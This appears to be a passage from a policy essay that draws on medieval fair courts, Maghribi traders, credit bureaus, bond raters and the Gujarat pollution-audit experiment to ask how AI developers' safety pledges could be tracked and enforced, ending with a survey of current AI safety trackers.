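A record is useful only if cheats can't escape it by changing their names. Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, point out that the 1990 model assumes fixed identities. They adapted it to online data markets, where an excluded seller can open a new account. In their simulation, 30% of sellers are fraudsters, and a certifier inspects data before each sale and shares records of past fraud. Buyers earn 0.54 a round, close to the maximum of 0.55, if the certifier also verifies sellers' identities. They earn only 0.30 if it doesn't and every excluded fraudster returns under a new name.

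Mano and colleagues also tried removing the inspections while keeping the records and identity checks. Far fewer purchases were fraudulent than when buyers relied only on their own experience, but each active fraudulent seller harmed 3.0 buyers a round instead of 1.9. As the known fraudulent sellers disappeared, more buyers chose the undetected ones, and a seller of data can supply any number of customers at once. A leading AI developer would struggle to escape its record by changing its name, but it too can sell one product to millions of people before anyone discovers a broken pledge.

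A cheat could also move to another market. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could rob someone at a small fair and return to Champagne with his right to trade intact. Their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat travelled between trading centres, which they count as a weakness.

According to Milgrom and colleagues, the authorities at the Champagne fairs admitted only merchants in good standing. A trader could therefore assume that anyone he met inside had paid any judgments they owed, so he didn't have to query a judge before every deal. The authorities also jailed cheats they caught at the fair. The judge in the model has no such power. Ogilvie and Edwards have since argued that the fairs depended on public courts.

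## The case that public courts enforced medieval contracts

The 1990 model includes a private judge because no court in it can make a cheat pay. Edwards and Ogilvie present evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2012) that a merchant who was owed money at the real fairs could choose among several courts able to enforce payment.

### The courts at the fairs

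The counts of Champagne ruled their region almost independently of France until 1285. The six fairs held each year in four of their towns brought in large revenues, so the counts had good reason to protect foreign merchants.

The counts of Champagne ran four levels of court. Mayors judged disputes in the villages. Above them, officials called prévôts judged commoners, and four baillis judged nobles, religious houses and foreign merchants. The highest court, the Jours de Troyes, heard appeals and the most important cases. At each fair, the prévôt also held court in a temporary wooden lodge.

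The fair-wardens were part of the state too, although Milgrom and colleagues had described them as private judges. The counts appointed them, and merchants could appeal against their decisions to the Jours de Troyes and, after France annexed Champagne in 1285, to the king's court in Paris. The wardens first appear in a record of 1174, which required them to announce a rule about weights and measures at the start of each fair. By the 1220s they held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain. By the 1260s they could fine people, confiscate goods and jail debtors.

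Town and church courts competed with the count's. In Provins the mayor's lodge stood beside the prévôt's, and court fees were the town's only regular revenue. A priory there controlled all justice for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and had so many cases that it usually sat until midnight on the last day. Foreign merchants sometimes chose these courts over the count's, which Edwards and Ogilvie take as the strongest evidence that the town courts were effective. But the person bringing a case usually picks the court, so a court may have been busy because it favoured creditors.

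### Excluding a whole city

A court in Provins could do little to a debtor who had already gone home to Florence, so the counts threatened to bar other people from the fairs. When Piacenzans robbed some Italian merchants on their way to Champagne in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation. In the 1280s, after a toll-keeper in Artois jailed a merchant from Ypres who was travelling to the fairs, the fair wardens threatened to exclude all the citizens of Artois.

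From about 1260 the wardens used the same threat to collect ordinary debts. A creditor would ask them to write to the authorities in the town where the debtor was staying and demand that they seize his goods or send him back. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten a fair-ban, which excluded all merchants under those authorities.

In 1299–1300, for example, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, although the debtor came from Florence. Greif had cited the fairs as a place where merchant communities answered for their members' debts. The London case fits that theory badly, because the wardens were trying to punish a government for failing to enforce a debt.

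The threat of a fair-ban often failed. The London authorities stalled the wardens for seven years and the Florentine authorities stalled them for four. The Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban, and in 1277 the king's court in Paris jailed the wardens for exceeding their authority. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that fair-bans can't explain the fairs' success. They found no evidence that anyone used a ban to enforce a merchant's contract before 1260, when the fairs had already dominated European trade for eighty years.

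Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that during those eighty years a debtor could escape the courts only by staying away from Champagne for good, which meant giving up profits he could not earn elsewhere. In their account, as in the private-enforcement view, a merchant pays because his future trade at the fairs is worth more than the debt. But they say fear of arrest keeps a cheat away, while the private-enforcement view says it is other merchants' refusal to deal with him.

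### How a king ruined the fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that the fairs rose and fell with their rulers' policies. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs was about 5,800 livres around 1275 and peaked at 8,383 in 1296. It then fell to 3,320 in 1298–99 and 1,760 around 1310.

The king by then was Philip IV of France, who wanted money and was in conflict with Flanders. On 2 January 1297, at the opening of the year's first fair, his officials arrested all the Flemish merchants and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Some of the merchants could then no longer pay their debts, and the authorities punished them with a fair-ban. Philip had arrested Italian merchants in 1291, and they had to pay repeatedly to keep trading in France. In 1303 he banned exports of wool and undyed cloth, which Italians had been coming to buy.

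Other explanations for the fairs' decline fit the evidence less well. Italian cloth-making expanded only in the 1320s, too late to have started the decline, and the new sea route to Flanders cost more than the road. War spread across Europe only after the fairs had begun to shrink, though it later made their decline permanent.

This is good evidence that a ruler can destroy a market, but weaker evidence that public courts had been enforcing the contracts. A private judge would have lost his power too, because few merchants will pay a judgment to keep their right to trade at a fair where the king may seize their goods.

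### The argument over the Maghribi letters

In a 2008 paper, Edwards and Ogilvie made a similar case against Greif's account of the Maghribi traders. They described traders who certified letters in Jewish courts and recorded debts in Muslim ones, and said the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They cited the historian Moshe Gil, who concluded that Maghribi partnerships were, with some exceptions, based on a court deed.

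They also doubted that news travelled well enough to support a boycott. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem who had died a year earlier. Khalluf, the trader who shared his pepper profits, told the same associate that he would never have become his partner "had I listened to what people say". The rumours, true or not, had not stopped the associate from finding a partner.

Greif replied that few of the surviving documents show merchants taking agents to court. His main collection has 745 documents, of which 29 come from courts. At most six of those, or about 0.8% of the collection, concern disputes between merchants and agents. Another 13 legal cases deal with the estates of agents who died abroad, which always had to go to court. An agent's estate had to be settled only once, while a merchant dealt with many agents in his lifetime, so disputes over agents should have been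 more common than estate cases if traders relied on courts to settle them. Greif also found that the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four such disputes among Maghribis, and that their footnotes mention one of them 13 times.

Edwards and Ogilvie object that records of cases in Muslim courts would have been in Arabic script, so people had no need to put them in a store for papers that might contain God's name. Greif answers that the store holds many legal papers in Arabic script, on matters such as property and debts, but none about a dispute between a Maghribi merchant and his agent.

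Even a perfect count of lawsuits would not show whether public courts enforced medieval contracts. Greif himself points out that a court may hear few cases because fear of being sued keeps everyone honest, or because nobody bothers to use it. Boycotts could likewise be rare either because the threat of one is enough or because merchants don't use them.

The way traders hired agents is more informative. About 75% of the relationships were "formal friendships", in which two traders handled each other's business without pay. This arrangement gave merchants the least legal protection available, so traders who relied on courts to discipline their agents are unlikely to have chosen it so often. The Jewish courts also awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments. One merchant formed a partnership in about 1075, received neither accounts nor money from his partner, and did not go to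 court until 1085.

Greif accepts that courts played a supporting role by making misconduct public, helping to define it, and dealing with debts that could be proved on paper. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the Maghribis' main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012, according to Greif's own history of the debate, they thought the evidence too thin to say how important the legal system was. In the published version of their article, they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts, but deny that the network was exclusive or had a clear membership.

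### A network with no clear edge

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein suggests that reputation could have worked without a clear membership. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), she studies more than 200 Maghribi letters and describes the traders as a small-world network of tight local clusters joined by a few long-distance ties.

Suppose 100 traders live in five ports, with 20 in each. Connecting every pair of traders would take 4,950 links. Connecting every pair within each port, and each pair of ports by a single link, takes only 960. A merchant in Fustat who wants to know about an agent in Palermo can ask the Fustat trader who writes to Palermo, and that trader's correspondent there can ask around. Slow letters therefore matter less than Edwards and Ogilvie supposed, because a merchant only has to be able to find out about an agent before hiring him, and news doesn't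 have to reach every trader in the Mediterranean.

Bernstein concludes that reputation could have supported the trade with little or no help from public courts. But reputation might fail in her network where one trader is the only link between two ports, because he can withhold bad news about his friends.

### A shared merchant law, and a grocer who cheated

The legal historian Emily Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argues that the law merchant could not have been a uniform European code. The most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, while customs varied by place and changed when merchants carried them elsewhere. Merchants could still trade internationally because brokers and other middlemen knew the local rules. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens adds that local governments protected merchants' legal rights.

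The 1990 model doesn't depend on such a code. Kadens's argument is mildly encouraging for AI safety pledges because developers may not need one worldwide standard if someone can explain to a customer in one country what a developer in another has promised.

Kadens's *Cheating Pays* (2019) describes a more troubling case. Francis Newton, a London grocer, cheated customers on weight for nearly ten years, even though he had the regular trading partners, gossiping community and powerful guild that private enforcement is supposed to need. London also had plenty of courts. In 1622 the Court of Star Chamber, a royal court, fined him £1,000 and made him apologise in front of his guild. More than 100 people had given evidence in three lawsuits, so his reputation was widely known.

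Newton stayed in business in the same place until he died in 1630. His old customers kept buying, merchants kept selling him expensive goods, and fathers kept sending him their sons as apprentices. He left land in the countryside and a working business in London.

Kadens explains this by distinguishing small cheats from big ones. A buyer notices when a barrel never arrives, but he may not notice when one is slightly light. If he does, the seller can call it a mistake and make up the difference. The buyer may also stay quiet because complaining isn't worth the trouble or because he needs the seller. A careful cheat is honest with customers who check, and they will later defend him sincerely. Outsiders then hear conflicting accounts of him and can't tell which to believe. Some customers may also expect a man who has just been caught to be careful for a while.

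Other London merchants of the period faked good reputations inside close networks, as Kadens describes in *The Dark Side of Reputation* (2019).

Newton's case doesn't show that courts are better at catching small cheats, since a court took years to punish him. But the court did make him pay a large fine, which gossip could not have done. A late or incomplete safety report is an AI developer's equivalent of a light barrel. The developer could blame a busy launch, and customers who had received everything they asked for would vouch for it. A reputation system that could punish a developer for abandoning its safety framework altogether might still miss many breaches this small.

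### Diamonds and cotton

Modern trades leave better records than medieval ones, and Bernstein has studied two that settle most of their disputes privately. Her 1992 article on New York diamond dealers, *Opting Out of the Legal System*, describes a club whose members agree in advance to take disputes between them to its arbitrators. The club can fine or suspend a member who goes to court instead. The arbitrators keep a case confidential if the loser pays. If he doesn't, the club posts his name and tells diamond exchanges in other countries, and he may find it hard to trade anywhere.

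American cotton merchants and textile mills have similar tribunals, which Bernstein (2001) describes in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*. Their trade associations write detailed rules, and a member who ignores a tribunal's decision risks expulsion. An independent inspector can decide whether a shipment met the contract, but Bernstein notes that the inspection doesn't show whether the seller sent the wrong cotton on purpose, or whether a buyer who wrongly rejected a shipment honestly thought it was substandard. Similarly, AI evaluators would find it easier to establish that a safety test was missing than to establish why.

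These trades are the best evidence that private enforcement can work. Their members know the rules, have agreed in advance on who will judge them, and would lose their livelihood if expelled. An AI developer takes on no comparable risk by signing the Seoul commitments.

But neither trade operates without a state. Under American law, the winner of an arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award and then collect it like any other judgment. Traders seldom need to do this, perhaps because losers fear expulsion or because they know a court would make them pay. Bernstein's studies show that private tribunals can handle most day-to-day enforcement, which both the private-enforcement view and the mixed view would predict.

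### What is left of the models

The 1990 theorems state what follows if traders can check a record, have enough future trade to lose and have no court to turn to. Historical evidence can't disprove them, but it can show whether those conditions ever existed together, and in Champagne they apparently did not. The Maghribis are a better example. Greif's evidence that they relied mainly on reputation to control agents is stronger than the evidence that they relied on courts, although their group was probably looser than his model assumes.

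The model can also show what a court adds. In the most demanding example from 1990, a cheat with a discount factor of 0.8 would give up a clean record worth 2.68 rather than pay 6. If the wardens could seize goods worth 4 before he got away, he would lose 6.68 by leaving and would rather pay. This illustrates the mixed view, since the record and the court together keep him honest when the record alone would not, though the court adds nothing if he keeps his goods out of its reach.

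The fair-ban is also a boycott, but a ruler orders it. Merchants at the fair do not have to decide whether to turn away a profitable partner, so they are not tempted to leave the punishing to others. If an AI developer broke a safety pledge, a government could similarly refuse to buy its models or close the national market to it. Customers who would never have given up a useful product to protect strangers would then have no choice. Like the wardens, the government could also press the developer's home country to enforce the pledge itself.

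The fairs suggest that a ban deters people only while the market is valuable and hard to replace, so a small country could do little to a leading developer by excluding it. Slow procedures are a bigger problem for AI than for cloth. London resisted the wardens for seven years, and a developer could release many models in that time. Officials who can exclude a cheat can also exclude a company that has broken no promise, just as Flemish merchants were excluded in 1297.

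## Credit bureaus and bond raters as sellers of reputation

Unlike a fair-ban, which a ruler had to order, a bank's refusal to lend to someone who has defaulted elsewhere needs no order, because the bank is protecting its own money. Credit bureaus and bond raters sell the information behind such decisions. Their history is the main evidence for the mixed view, which gives both shared records and the law a part in enforcement. It is also relevant to who should pay AI evaluators, the bodies that test a developer's models or inspect its work from the inside.

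### The Mercantile Agency

In the 1830s a New York wholesaler might sell on credit to a country shopkeeper he had never met. Some wholesalers formed the Merchants Vigilance Association and hired a man to travel and report on customers, but the effort was short-lived, according to Financial History (2017). Lewis Tappan's later attempt was more successful. He was a textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the panic of 1837, according to a book excerpt on the history website Bunk. In 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency, which sold reports on the creditworthiness of businesses around the country.

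Tappan went door to door looking for subscribers. He found correspondents through his business and anti-slavery contacts, and when those ran out he recruited local lawyers. Twice a year the correspondents reported details such as a trader's capital and how long he had lived in the area, and clerks in New York copied the reports into large ledgers. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Purifying the Air of American Business* puts the number of agents at more than 700 by 1846. The firm had offices in eighteen American cities by 1861, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*.

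The agency paid its correspondents indirectly, by giving them the exclusive right to collect debts owed to its subscribers, according to SNAC, an online guide to historical archives. This kept the reports cheap. It also tied the private record to the courts from the beginning, since a lawyer's demand for payment is more effective when he can sue.

Subscribers paid for everything else. A wholesaler about to ship goods wants to know the truth about a customer, so the agency had little reason to flatter the shopkeepers it reported on. Companies that buy AI models could fund an evaluator the same way, and it would have little reason to flatter developers. But it would investigate what its subscribers wanted to know, probably whether a model is reliable and keeps their data safe. Few would pay to learn whether the developer had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

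### Why a lender consults the record

*Promise Keeping in the Great Society*, by the economist Daniel Klein (1992), models credit reporting as a formal and very precise kind of gossip. In a small town everybody knows who doesn't pay, but in a large society without a bureau, a shopper could default at one store and open an account at the next, and stores that expected this would refuse credit. A bureau links the shopper's dealings with different stores, so what he does at one affects how the others treat him.

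Klein and Richner (1992), in *In Defense of the Credit Bureau*, add that small debts are rarely worth a lawsuit. A customer who owes a department store a modest sum pays partly out of honesty and partly to keep his credit record clean. They quote Adam Smith, who thought the Dutch kept their word better than other Europeans because they traded more and had more to lose. They conclude that credit bureaus "help to turn consumers into Dutchmen".

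Lenders who can see credit records have their own financial reason to refuse past defaulters, so nobody has to organise a boycott. Suppose a lender offers $100 and asks for $110 back, so that it breaks even if about 91% of borrowers repay. Four-fifths of applicants have clean records and repay 95% of the time. The rest have defaulted before and repay 45% of the time. A lender who can't tell them apart expects 85% to repay and turns everyone away. A lender who can see the records makes an average of $4.50 on each loan to an applicant with a clean record and would lose an average of $50.50 on each loan to a past defaulter, so it lends only to the first group. Seeing the records is therefore worth an average of $3.60 per applicant, while a basic report in the United States cost about a dollar in the late 1990s.

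This lender would turn away past defaulters even if every other lender welcomed them. The Maghribi merchants in Greif's model had a weaker reason to refuse to deal with a cheat, because it depended on other merchants refusing too. A customer would have the same kind of reason as the lender to avoid an AI developer if broken safety pledges predicted trouble for the customer, such as leaked data or sudden product changes, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

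### Why lenders contribute to it

Each lender would like to read its rivals' records while keeping its own records secret. Jappelli and Pagano (1999), in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, describe how bureaus prevent this through a rule called reciprocity. A lender may see the common file only if it supplies its own data promptly and accurately, and the bureau can fine or expel a lender that doesn't. American Express once declined to share its data, but it bought so many reports that the bureaus kept selling to it.

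Lenders also withhold information when they fear competition, because a bank that reports its good customers helps other banks find them. Karapetyan and Stacescu (2011), in *Information Sharing and Information Acquisition*, present a model in which banks tend to prefer a jointly owned bureau, but such a bureau has restricted coverage. An evaluator jointly owned and funded by the leading AI developers might have similar gaps.

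Lenders exchange reports about their borrowers, and AI developers might exchange reports about hackers or dangerous users in the same way. Reciprocity would be harder to arrange for AI pledges, because a developer gains little by reporting its own broken promises. Customers and employees could report them instead, but they would need protection and a reason to do so.

A credit bureau's power to deter default also depends on what it records. Some bureaus share only "black" information, meaning defaults and late payments, while others add "white" information such as a borrower's income and total debts. Jappelli and Pagano describe a model in which white information weakens the deterrent, because a borrower whom every lender knows to be sound has less to fear from one bad entry. This is a reason for an AI evaluator to report each broken pledge separately, since a developer's good work elsewhere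 could hide it in an overall grade.

Credit bureaus sell to lenders, so borrowers suffer most from mistakes that lenders hardly notice. The bureau TRW once marked all 1,400 taxpayers in Norwich, Vermont, as delinquent after a clerk copied the wrong list of names. Klein and Richner, who argued against tighter regulation, say accuracy is in a bureau's own interest, but American law already obliged bureaus to investigate consumers' complaints.

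### Whether people repay more

Jappelli and Pagano sent questionnaires to bureaus and central banks in 49 countries and compared credit markets with and without shared records. Their credit-risk score runs from 0 to 50, where 50 is the riskiest, and covers 35 of the 40 countries in the table.

| | No sharing | Black information only | Black and white information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 10 | 23 |
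| Bank lending as a share of GDP | 31% | 68% | 66% |
| Credit-risk score | 15.2 | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The countries without shared records were also poorer and had weaker legal systems. After allowing for these differences, Jappelli and Pagano still estimate that sharing raises bank lending by more than 20% of GDP and lowers the risk score by three or four points. The lending result is firmer, because the risk score comes from a survey of international bankers and includes dangers that no credit bureau can prevent, such as governments seizing investments. Only seven countries had no sharing, and while sharing may increase lending, a large credit market may also encourage lenders to set up a bureau.

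In the same data, stronger rule of law also went with more lending and less risk, which fits the mixed view. Of the 46 central banks that replied, 19 ran public registers, to which lenders had to report by law. Governments were less likely to create a register where a private bureau already existed. Jappelli and Pagano found no difference between the effects of public registers and private bureaus, which also fits the mixed view. If AI developers won't share safety records voluntarily, a compulsory register might therefore work as well as voluntary sharing.

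Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a credit record. Brown and Zehnder (2007), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up a small credit market in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. When borrowers and lenders could not deal with each other repeatedly, the market collapsed without a credit registry, because lenders rightly expected borrowers to default. Adding a registry significantly increased repayment and lending. When borrowers and lenders could choose to keep dealing with each other, the registry made little difference to repayment, because borrowers already repaid to keep their lender. It did make borrowers less dependent on one lender, who could otherwise take a larger share of the gains.

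Many businesses have long-running contracts with an AI developer, and they may still need a shared record, though this experiment might seem to suggest otherwise. A lender always knows when a borrower hasn't paid, whereas a customer that never hears about a skipped safety test can't punish the developer for it, however long they have worked together.

Fehr and Zehnder, in *Reputation and Credit Market Formation*, ran a similar experiment and added courts. Credit almost disappeared when lenders had neither reputation nor law to rely on, but reputation alone was enough to sustain it. Legal enforcement increased trade but had little effect on overall efficiency, partly because people relied less on their relationships. Law and reputation can therefore interfere with each other, which proponents of the mixed view tend to overlook.

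*Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard, and Credit Information Systems* (2007) combines a natural experiment with a field experiment and finds that better credit records reduce default overall, even though lenders respond by making larger loans, which borrowers are more likely to default on.

Publishing a record can cause the failure it warns of. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2009), in *Public Information and Coordination*, studied a government's decision to disclose credit information on every borrower with debts below $200,000. Lenders who privately thought badly of a firm cut its credit as soon as they heard that other lenders would learn their opinion, before they had learned anything new themselves. Each was apparently afraid of being the last to withdraw. Defaults rose on average. An evaluator's unfavorable report could likewise hurt an AI developer much more once every customer and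 investor knows that the others have read it, so a mistaken report could do a lot of damage.

### When the borrower pays the rater

Bond raters such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade the debts of companies and governments by how likely the borrower is to default, with AAA as the top grade. Investors once paid for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, anyone can read a rating for free, and the raters earn money even if readers won't pay. But Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that an issuer wants a high rating, which lowers its borrowing costs, and doesn't necessarily want an accurate one.

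*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) measures how charging issuers affected ratings, using the fact that Moody's began to do so four years before S&P. It compares the grades that both firms gave to the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

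That looks like bias, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) suggests another explanation. A company may show more confidential information to a rater it has hired, and S&P's earlier grades could have been too low because it knew less. Bonsall found that raters that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, compared with raters that charged investors. Better information could explain why grades rose for issuers with a lot to prove, but it is less clear why grades would rise most where the fees were highest.

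AI evaluators face the same trade-off between access and independence, and access matters even more to them. A bond rater can learn a good deal from published accounts, but an outsider may learn very little about tests that a developer runs in private. Evaluators can gain access by letting the developer pay them, but a law or contract could guarantee it without making the developer their client.

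### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

In the years before 2008, raters gave high grades to many securities built from pools of home loans, then failed to downgrade them in time. Moody's employees later testified that the company had encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it went public in 2000. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that after going public, Moody's became more generous than S&P towards both ordinary corporate bonds and these pooled securities, especially where it had a greater conflict of interest. The paper found little evidence that the higher grades were any better at predicting default.

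The raters knew at the time that their reputations were valuable. Becker and Milbourn quote a June 2007 analyst's report in which S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues".

One reason that this didn't protect investors is that mistakes take so long to show. Suppose an honest rater earns 1 a year and its discount factor, *d*, is 0.9, which makes its business worth 10 today. If it inflates its grades, it earns an extra *g* each year until investors find out after *T* years, and then it loses everything. Inflating pays when

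(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*^*T*) > 1

If investors find out after one year, *g* must be more than 9, but if they take ten years, it only has to be more than about 0.54. If an AI evaluator overlooks a rare danger, the mistake may go uncorrected for just as long, or may never come to light if the developer is lucky.

Law can weaken the deterrent further. Many banks, insurers and pension funds operate under rules that refer to credit ratings, so issuers may need a rating even when investors doubt it. A government that required AI developers to obtain a certificate, without checking the certifiers, could likewise create demand for certificates even if people doubted them.

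### More raters to choose from

More competition among raters may not make ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and that those grades were less informative about risk, when a third rater, Fitch, had a larger share of the market. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others, which allowed the researchers to compare them. In one of their calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

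Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good name worth protecting. In the example above, if a rival halves the rater's honest earnings and clients still offer as much for a generous grade, *g* doubles relative to those earnings. Issuers may also have shopped around for the best grade, although Becker and Milbourn found that individual bonds rated by Fitch tended to have lower grades from the other two agencies.

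*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes this finding. It adjusted for hidden differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated grades, but doesn't by itself explain why S&P's grades became worse at predicting default.

For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the effect of competition depended on the rival. S&P and Moody's gave higher grades after Fitch gained market share and lower grades after DBRS, a smaller rater, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate grades. On this evidence, it would be risky to let AI developers choose among competing evaluators and hope that the most honest one wins.

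### The Gujarat audits

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. A typical textile plant's audit cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

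Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
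- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing more honest firms.

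The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, which included cutting off water and electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

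This is stronger evidence than the bond studies because the plants were assigned at random. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the researchers made the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

The September 2026 accord has each AI developer hire its own external auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Under a better system, developers could still fund the audits through a levy paid into a common fund, as long as somebody else chose the evaluator, set the fee and paid a second team to repeat some of the tests. The second team would need the same access to the models as the first, and two competent teams might disagree about a model more often than two engineers would about a chimney's emissions. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from.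 Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous capabilities.

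## What AI safety trackers and evaluators do now

Few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous capabilities, so many public judgments of AI developers come from trackers, which score companies mainly on published information. A tracker needs little money and nobody's permission, but it can't score what a developer doesn't disclose. An evaluator learns more by working with the developer, but the developer decides how much to show and sets conditions on what the evaluator may publish.

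### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest tracker, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. It used research papers, news articles, benchmark results and company documents, and sent the companies a questionnaire on matters they rarely discuss publicly, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded each company from A to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.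 The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Meta scored 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 1. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Seven experts graded each company in six domains, giving 42 grades per company. If all 42 count equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had three or four of them been one notch higher. The judge in the 1990 law merchant model didn't have to make such fine distinctions, because a trader either had an unpaid judgment or didn't.

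The overall grade also combines promise-keeping with other measures of a developer's conduct. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause, and the first recommendation to the company is to restore it. Anthropic still ranked first overall, and its B- for safety frameworks was the best grade in that domain. Those results are defensible, since the Future of Life Institute told four of the nine companies to publish a full framework. But a customer who read only the overall grade would not learn about the weakened pledge.

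The Index can also be slow to reflect a breach. If a developer broke a pledge on 4 June 2026, the breach could not affect its grade until the next edition, about six months later.

### Grading the frameworks

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, uses its Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the sixteen original Seoul signatories on whether they published the safety frameworks they had promised. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. All sixteen had signed the text, so none could object that it had never agreed to the standard.

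If a company later weakens its framework, the tracker can't automatically mark that as a breach. The Seoul text reproduced by AGORA allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain their reasons in public. A company that does explain the change may have kept this part of its pledge.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses its own criteria instead. Its July 2025 ratings, described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), scored developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework that didn't mention a subject scored 0% on it, and exemplary implementation scored 100%. Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%. A developer could keep every promise in a thin framework and still score badly, so these percentages are more useful for comparing frameworks than for finding out which developers broke their promises.

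None of these trackers exists mainly to advise customers about to sign a contract. The Future of Life Institute wants to help policymakers and the public, and hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". SaferAI says it aims for better risk management and more accountable companies, in a statement that appears in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*.

### When the updates stop

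A record also has to be current. In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI developers on actions they should take. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* describes the project as unfunded and "just me". Some of its standards were very demanding. No company scored above 5% on the standard for protecting model weights and code from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

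The site now carries a notice that Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. By then it had run for about seventeen months.

The old scores can mislead readers because they don't reflect improvements a developer has made, or pledges it has broken, since 2025. Grades can also go out of date on trackers that are still maintained. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute, so a grade from early 2025 may refer to a document that is no longer in force.

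New scorers do appear. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate risk-management assessment that UC Berkeley produced in April 2026. But a new scorer with different criteria doesn't automatically continue an earlier scorer's record.

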